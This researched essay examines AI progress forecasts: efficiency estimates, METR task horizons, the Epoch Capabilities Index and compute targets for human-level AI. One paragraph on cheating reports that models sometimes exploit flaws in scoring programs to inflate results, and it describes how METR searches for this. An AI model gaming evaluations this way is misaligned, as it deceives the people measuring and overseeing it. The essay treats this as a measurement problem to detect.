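The MIRI analysis estimates efficiency gains without modelling how capability depends on compute. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it lists the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. At the median level, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement gives a factor of 57, which is rounded to 60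 in the title.

Estimates for single capability levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level with the highest rate, using a great deal of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Methods did not improve that much in a week. Still, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports, in reply to a critic, that removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model lowers the weighted average only to 44x and leaves the median at 16x. A more persistent problem is that the method always selects the lowest compute figure, so an underestimate of one model's compute can set the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect.

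The post estimates overall catch-up at 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. It predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the index using about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of that model's compute. The critic, who considered the method unreliable, predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth. These forecasts are so close that the outcome is unlikely to settle the disagreement over the method.

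### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the definition, even within one dataset. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50, or about 8,000 if smaller developers are included. This minimum also reflects one company's private techniques and whatever made one particular model unusually efficient.

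Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best models of their first and last periods. But their last frontier model is GPT-4.5, which GPT-5 later outperformed with less training compute, so methods may matter more at the frontier now.

The estimates also cover different periods. Most of the data behind the 3x figure predates reasoning training, which alone may have improved efficiency by about 10x. The recent estimates include some of that gain, but few developers publish how much compute they use for post-training.

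Better data also explains part of the gains. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3 does much better on benchmarks, but Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. An efficiency gain measured on benchmarks may therefore overstate the gain on tasks that developers did not target.

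Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data by training small models on combinations of public model designs and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12x efficiency gain and the newest design 3.7x. Together they gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, well below the 44x that comes from multiplying the two gains. The experiment omits synthetic data, tokenisers (the software that splits text into word fragments) and any gain that appears only in large models. It also covers only public research, so it leaves out progress that leading companies made in private.

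Another recent figure is close to the older estimates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. This figure measures only catch-up to a very old model.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
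| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability on the common scale | to 2025 | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Index score, cheapest model so far | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Benchmark score, shared improvements only | 2022–2025 | about 3.5x |
| Patel and Han | Scores on easy tests, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
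| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | about 2.5x |

Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, now guesses that efficiency improves about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He is uneasy about such a figure because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different.

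### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000x gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested:

- activation functions, which transform the signals inside a model;
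- positional encodings, which represent word order;
- normalisation, which keeps those signals in a stable range;
- learning-rate schedules, which set how far each training step changes the model;
- optimisers, which calculate the change.

Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than 2x, and the common learning-rate schedules barely differed. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together predicts that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Adding published estimates for changes the researchers could not test, such as better data and tokenisers, still left the total below 100x.

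Scale could explain most of the missing gain. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. At a fairly high loss, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023.

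| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352x | Yes |
| From "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling | 3.7x | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6x | No |
| Total | about 3,360x | |

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules are two ways to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more data. The Kaplan rule gave too little to data, and the waste grew with scale. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total efficiency gain in logarithmic terms. The total equals 2.1x a year and leaves a factor of 6.5 in the earlier estimate unexplained.

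A developer working at a small scale would have gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP, the improvement over a decade may be only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law gives over the same time.

If both loss curves are straight lines on logarithmic axes and the newer one is steeper, then

efficiency gain = constant × F^s

where s depends on how much the slopes differ. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern transformer's gain over an LSTM grows 63% a year as compute grows 4.1x a year, which implies that s is about 0.35. This growth needs no new inventions, because developers only have to keep using the same design in larger models. If compute grew 1.5x a year, the gain would grow about 15% a year, and if compute stopped growing, so would the gain.

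The choice of comparison matters just as much. Measured against an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the same series of models has an efficiency gain that stays at 2x. A forecaster could therefore be right to predict rapid efficiency growth relative to an old design even if developers gained nothing further relative to today's design.

The study's main weakness is that its 2023 figures extrapolate the curve about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, though the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller. The study also stops at 2023, includes no experiments on data and leaves out reinforcement learning. The evidence that scale matters is good, but the size of the effect at today's frontier is much less certain.

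### Effective compute over five years

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The table compares efficiency growth of 3x and 6x a year, with training compute growing 4.5x a year in both cases.

| | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain after five years | 243x | 7,776x |
| Growth of training compute | about 1,850x | about 1,850x |
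| Growth of effective compute | about 450,000x | about 14 million x |
| Time for effective compute to grow a million-fold | 5.3 years | 4.2 years |

Doubling the annual rate brings a fixed target only 13 months closer. But across the full 1x to 50x range from the common scale, five-year growth in effective compute varies from 1,850x to almost 600 billion x.

Published forecasts use quite different growth rates. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5x for cheaper hardware, 2.5x for rising investment and 3x for efficiency, and round the product down from 11.25x to 10x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 5x a year for compute and 2x to 6x for efficiency. The product is 10x to 30x a year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 to 24 million over five years.

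Other forecasts take their rate from image recognition. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from 2.5x a year and adjusts for the difference between fields. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) plots a curve at the 16-month doubling time from 2020, which gives an efficiency gain of only about 13x in five years. Using a catch-up rate of 60x a year would instead make the projection too high. With compute growing 4.5x a year, effective compute would grow more than a trillion-fold in five years, but much of the 60x may come from copying existing models.

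### Whether the two factors are independent

Multiplying the growth rates of compute and efficiency works as a description of the past, but as a forecast it assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. That assumption fails when some efficiency gains depend on scale. Suppose efficiency has grown 3x a year while compute grew 4.5x, and that part of the gain rises with the 0.35 power of compute, as in the comparison with LSTMs. The 3x is then the product of about 1.7x from larger scale and 1.8x from new methods. If compute growth fell to 1.5x a year, efficiency growth would fall to about 2x. Effective compute would then grow about 270x in five years, compared with 1,850x if efficiency growth stayed at 3x.

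Researchers also need compute to find improvements. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. According to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, many ideas look good in small models and then fail in large ones. Other ideas may work only in large models, and researchers short of compute would miss them.

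Efficiency gains also depend on people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the workforce at AI labs has grown about 140% a year since ChatGPT's release. Even if compute had no effect on efficiency, the past rate of gains came from a rapidly growing research effort.

AI could replace some of that effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. In their model, that gain would have to be at least 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating without more human labour or training compute. They consider both figures very uncertain and think the 9% is rising.

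The best argument for treating the factors as separate comes from improvements in training data. Epoch AI observes that capability improved for about a year with little growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely cause than scale-dependent methods. Developers may be able to keep improving their data even if the size of their training runs levels off. But their total compute was still growing quickly during that year, so they had more for experiments and generating data. A proper test would need a period in which experimental compute levelled off too.

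Even then, the effect might take time to appear. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicts a lag of perhaps two or three years between a slowdown in compute and a slowdown in AI progress. Steady efficiency gains in the first year or two after compute levels off would therefore be weak evidence that such gains are independent of compute.

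## Capability: task horizons and benchmark indices

A forecaster who knows how fast compute and efficiency will grow still has to work out what the resulting models could do. Many forecasters skip that step and extrapolate the trend in a direct measure of performance, usually METR's task horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How METR measures a task horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to 30 hours. One of the easiest is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, while one eight-hour task requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies. A computer program scores every attempt.

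METR measured the length of each task by timing skilled people, most of them outside contractors, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which suits times that differ by multiples. For 21 tasks, METR had to estimate the length instead.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve:

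chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, σ is again the logistic function, and h and β are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% task horizon. β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% task horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% ones. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% task horizon of one hour would then complete 88% of six-minute tasks, 64% of half-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

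The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of leading models' task horizons, plotted against their release dates. The horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The researchers trust this slope more than any single model's value, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

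### The projection to month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues estimated when a model would reach a task horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI better than most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would also surpass humans at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that task horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. However, the forecast covers only software and research tasks, a narrower range than the general knowledge work in Ngo's threshold.

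Extrapolating the 2019–2025 trend gave a central date of mid-2029. The paper gives the range as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in its introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in its discussion. The shorter range matches the stated 80% interval of about two years. The 2024–2025 trend alone pointed to 2027 or even late 2026, but that trend was based on only seven models.

The researchers calculated the range by rerunning the forecast thousands of times with random changes to the tasks, models, human times and fitting method. The range is narrow because task horizons grow so fast that errors in their level have little effect on the date. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only about 23 months. The calculation leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which the researchers thought caused most of their uncertainty.

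They also checked whether the trend depended on their choice of tasks:

- **Without the shortest tasks.** The trend from 2023 to 2025 agreed with the trend since 2019.
- **On another benchmark.** SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software, also showed exponential growth. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The time estimates for the easier faults were probably too low, which would exaggerate the growth.
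- **On messier tasks.** The researchers rated tasks on 16 features, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate.
- **On METR's own software problems.** Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

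These checks support the growth rate of task horizons better than their absolute length. With a doubling time of 207 days, a gap of 5 to 18 times equals 16 to 28 months of growth, so the forecast date depends on whether the target is a month of a newcomer's work or a month of an expert's.

The central forecast has so far been too slow. Counting back from mid-2029 at 207 days per doubling puts a 12-hour horizon in about May 2027. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, 15 months earlier than forecast. Starting from o3, the latest data point at the time, instead of the fitted line would have reduced the error to about nine months.

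### The corrections of 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger task suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The table compares estimates for the same models on both suites.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
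|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

When METR changed its test tasks, its estimate of the task horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because it kept the old estimates for the earliest models. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The models were the same, so a forecaster extrapolating the trend since 2023 would have moved the predicted date of a 2,000-hour task horizon about eight months earlier because the test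 changed.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12, roughly a month of growth at recent rates. The trend hardly changed. Poleg, who charts METR's results, later gave doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

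In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned in a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

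### How the window changes the dates

The doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days correspond to growth of about 3.4x, 6.9x and 17x a year. The dates in the table come from applying each doubling time to a starting value of 12 hours in February 2026, and are not forecasts.

| Period used | Doubling time | 40-hour week | 167-hour month | 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
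| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | January 2027 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

Only the first two projected dates for a 40-hour task horizon have passed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If its task horizon is about 40 hours, the date projected from the 131-day rate was right to within three weeks, while the 89-day rate's date was about two months too early and the 207-day rate's about five months too late. This test is rough because the 40-hour figure is secondhand, rounded and based on a new set of tasks, and an earlier model may have reached 40 hours first.

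Growth also beat a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR. In January 2026 she expected a task horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She started from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, assumed a little less than two doublings a year, then raised the estimate in case growth had sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. A 40-hour result in September would put the outcome at or above her 80th percentile with almost four months left in the year.

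Starting again from 40 hours in September 2026, the task horizon would reach one month in March 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, at the end of May 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in November 2027 if it doubles every 207 days. All three dates are earlier than the range in the 2025 paper.

Forecasters cannot choose a window on statistical grounds alone. The records since 2023 and 2024 are too short for Farmer and Lafond's error formula to give a finite value, and the longer record mixes models from before and after reasoning training. A forecaster who uses the 89-day rate needs a reason to think that whatever sped up progress in 2024 will continue. Kwa and colleagues expected the trend to speed up as models were trained for autonomous work and, eventually, as AI contributed to research, but they thought limits on compute could slow it.

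### Few very long tasks

Of the 31 tasks in METR's January suite that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the lengths of the rest. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At recent rates, growing from the bottom of that range to the top would take six to nine months.

Some of the human times may also be too short. METR counts only successful attempts, and on many long tasks fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The people had a task horizon of about 1.5 hours when fitted the same way as the models, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered this artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early. If the long tasks take people longer than their stated lengths, METR has underestimated the best models.

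METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones. The November suite partly meets this need, but the human completion times for its longest tasks are again estimates.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a related objection. Once METR assumes a logistic curve, solving one more task is almost enough to keep a new model on the trend, and METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier. METR warns readers not to treat its list of models as a complete record, and the 2025 paper found that different weightings and fitting methods barely changed the slope. But those checks all use the same models and much the same tasks, so they can't rule out that the choice of models and tasks affects the slope.

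The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so the fast growth since then includes this easy stretch. The stretch can't explain all of the speed-up, because the longest horizon grew from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in just under a year, a doubling time of about 97 days.

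### The 50% bar and cheating

An employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out the large gap between the 50% and 80% task horizons. METR replies that the two grow at almost the same rate (the 80% doubling time in the 2025 paper was 204 days), and that it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, requiring a higher success rate delays every forecast date by a fixed amount. A fivefold gap between horizons adds about seven months at the 89-day doubling time and 16 months at the 207-day doubling time.

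The delay is much less certain for near-perfect reliability. On the logistic curve with β = 0.86, the 99% task horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If success instead has a half-life, so that the chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by a fixed amount, the 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter. METR considers the 99% horizon too hard to measure, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

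A 50% task horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a task horizon of a little over two hours on the original suite. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The usefulness of such a model therefore depends on whether the user can tell in advance which of these groups a task falls into.

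Models can also inflate their results by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. METR searches for this with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores. If undetected cheating raised the success rate at a model's true task horizon from 50% to 60%, a logistic curve with the same β would overstate the horizon by a factor of 1.6. A constant amount of cheating would raise the trend line without changing its slope, but if newer models cheated more, or hid it better, part of the measured growth would come from cheating.

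### How well the tasks represent real work

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Davis, two critics of AI forecasting, praise the care that went into METR's tasks but reject the graph's vertical axis as arbitrary. The time a person takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mainly on the passage's length. Someone could therefore build two reasonable sets of tasks on which GPT-4 succeeds half the time, one with an average length of 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes. They also object that software may differ from other work, particularly because companies can generate extra training data for problems that a computer can check.

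Their argument is strong against treating a task horizon as a general level of ability, and METR agrees that a two-hour task horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. The argument is weaker against the growth rate, because if another set of tasks gave horizons ten times longer for every model, the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would differ only if the ratio between the two sets' horizons changed over time, as it would if developers concentrated on the kinds of task METR uses.

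METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines task horizons in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends at different levels, though many of the data were less reliable than in the original study. METR expects task horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

The November update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America.

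Companies have begun to publish data on their own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

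In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam uses these data to argue that the benchmark trends are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that the 80% task horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

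A rough calculation suggests that how fast the task horizon grows depends on the success rate used to define it. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month puts the 50% task horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% task horizon hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. These values are very uncertain because each curve has only two points, but they are consistent with agents improving on long tasks faster than they become reliable on short ones. METR's finding that the 50% and 80% trends match may therefore not hold for real research.

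The difference in level may be partly due to which humans the estimates use for comparison. A working week is about 18 times as long as a 50% task horizon of 2.2 hours, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, this could explain much of the gap at 50%. Naam's larger gaps at 80% are harder to explain this way.

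### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which requires benchmark scores but not the time humans take to complete tasks. The method takes models with results on at least four benchmarks and estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by minimising the squared errors in the predicted scores. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves those predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI has to set the scale by convention.

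A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models beat the method's predictions on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the latest scores. GPT-6 Astra is first overall with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164.

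Epoch AI estimates that frontier capability began improving faster around April 2024. The scores in the *Rosetta Stone* paper show the same pattern. GPT-4 scored 1.60 units in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 1.67 a year later. GPT-5 then reached 2.65 in August 2025, a rate of about 0.7 units a year. Starting from GPT-4 exaggerates the change, because GPT-4 was a large jump. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the frontier rose 16 points on the published index in 13 months, or about 15 a year. Epoch AI reports a similar rate of 14 a year since September 2024, so the public frontier shows no clear further acceleration.

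METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work at the company by four METR researchers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR's central estimate was that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3x to 3x. METR judged that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

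Both findings can be true. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, and Naam argues that much of the company's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the change. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about doubling the growth rate of the whole frontier on this evidence.

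### Why a linear index is no easier to project

A forecast looks less uncertain when it extends an index that rises by 14 points a year than when it extends a task horizon that doubles every few months, because index points behave like logarithms. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% task horizon, so 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or growth of about 7x. If the frontier rises between 12 and 16 points a year from Astra's 166, it will reach between 191 and 199 in October 2028. The task horizon would grow about 32-fold at the lower score and 100-fold at the higher one. An index score also doesn't show what a model could do until someone converts it into another measure.

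The *Rosetta Stone* paper made such a conversion. Its researchers compared their capability scores with METR's results and got

task horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is capability. The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the task horizon. The frontier was rising 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The paper describes this as a doubling time of around five months, although the formula gives about four.

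The paper extends the trend three years, from October 2025 to October 2028, and projects a task horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of the interval match the formula only if a week has 168 hours, so 17 weeks is about 2,860 hours, or 1.4 working years, and the interval is about 440 to 5,000 hours.

The central value is sensitive to small differences in the score. Starting from GPT-5's 2.65 units, three years of growth at 0.55 units a year gives 4.3, which the formula converts to 7.9 weeks. The paper's text gives a score of around 4.4, or 11 weeks, and reaching 17 weeks requires a score of about 4.5. An increase of 0.2 units, which takes less than five months at this rate, therefore doubles the resulting horizon.

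The interval is also too narrow for a full forecast. Its ends are calculated by putting the slowest and fastest estimated growth rates into the formula, so it doesn't account for errors in the formula or future changes in the trend. The formula relies on models with task horizons of a few hours at most, but the projection applies it to tasks hundreds of times longer.

So far the projection looks slightly low. For September 2026, the paper's growth rate and formula give a task horizon of about 19 hours counting from October 2025, or 27 hours counting from GPT-5's release, while GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is a working week. The 131-day rate from METR's data gives about 2,000 hours for October 2028, well inside the paper's interval. That agreement is weak confirmation, because the formula also gets its hours from METR's data.

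## From a projected number to a target such as human-level AI

To forecast human-level AI from a trend in compute or task horizons, forecasters must decide what value would be enough. They have based this threshold on the human brain, on scaling laws that relate a model's errors to its training compute, and on judgements about the length of task an AI must be able to complete.

An error in the target value shifts the forecast date more if the series is growing slowly when it reaches the target. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI needs 10^30 FLOP with the methods of July 2025, when the largest known training run used 5 × 10^26. Effective compute then has to grow 2,000-fold, which takes 2.9 years at 13.5x a year and gives a date of mid-2028. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the date moves by log 10 ÷ log 13.5, or 0.88 years, to spring 2029. But if growth falls to 3x a year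 in mid-2028, the same tenfold error moves the date by 2.1 years.

### Requirements based on the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report compared a brain-based estimate of the compute required with the compute developers could afford over time. As Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the date then follows from simple division.

Estimates based on the brain leave the compute needed for human-level AI very uncertain. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, gives two figures in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). The brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Developers passed that level around 2023 without producing human-level AI, which suggests that their training methods are worse than the brain's. Evolution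 had to find the brain's methods, and physical limits cap the useful computation in that search at about 10^45 FLOP. The two figures are 21 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take nearly 19 years to cover at 13.5x growth a year.

Erdil turns this range into a probability by assuming that the compute needed to discover good enough methods is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what AI developers have used so far (10^26 to 10^30 FLOP in total) and 10^45. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of reaching the required amount. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for worse methods with more compute.

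Cotra had to judge how far AI methods fell short of the brain, and put the gap at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. In a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects that she based this estimate on comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argues that most of these comparisons have little to do with how good learning algorithms were in 2020, so the estimate would hardly have changed if the algorithms had been much better or worse.

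Cotra's median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Alexander considers the original about twenty years too late, and mainly blames her forecast of algorithmic progress rather than the brain comparison. In a passage of his retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, he says she forecast spending and chip prices almost correctly but expected algorithmic efficiency to improve 30% a year, when it improved about 200%. Over ten years, those rates give gains of about 14x and 59,000x. The mistake therefore had the same effect as setting the compute requirement more than 4,000 times too high, so her late date is poor evidence against the requirement itself.

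### Requirements based on scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses a target based on text instead of the brain. The target is based on how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read to tell it reliably from a human expert's. Epoch AI reasons that a model can probably do scientific work if the expert would have to read a whole scientific paper, and that cheap scientific work would transform the economy.

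A scaling law connects that length to compute. Subtract the loss that no model could remove, and the remainder measures how much a model's text differs from human text, and so how much evidence each token gives the reader. Halving the remainder doubles the number of tokens an ideal reader needs. With Epoch AI's central parameters, and compute divided efficiently between model size and data, the remainder shrinks with roughly the 0.15 power of compute. The requirement therefore rises as

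required compute ∝ (tokens an ideal reader needs)^6.5

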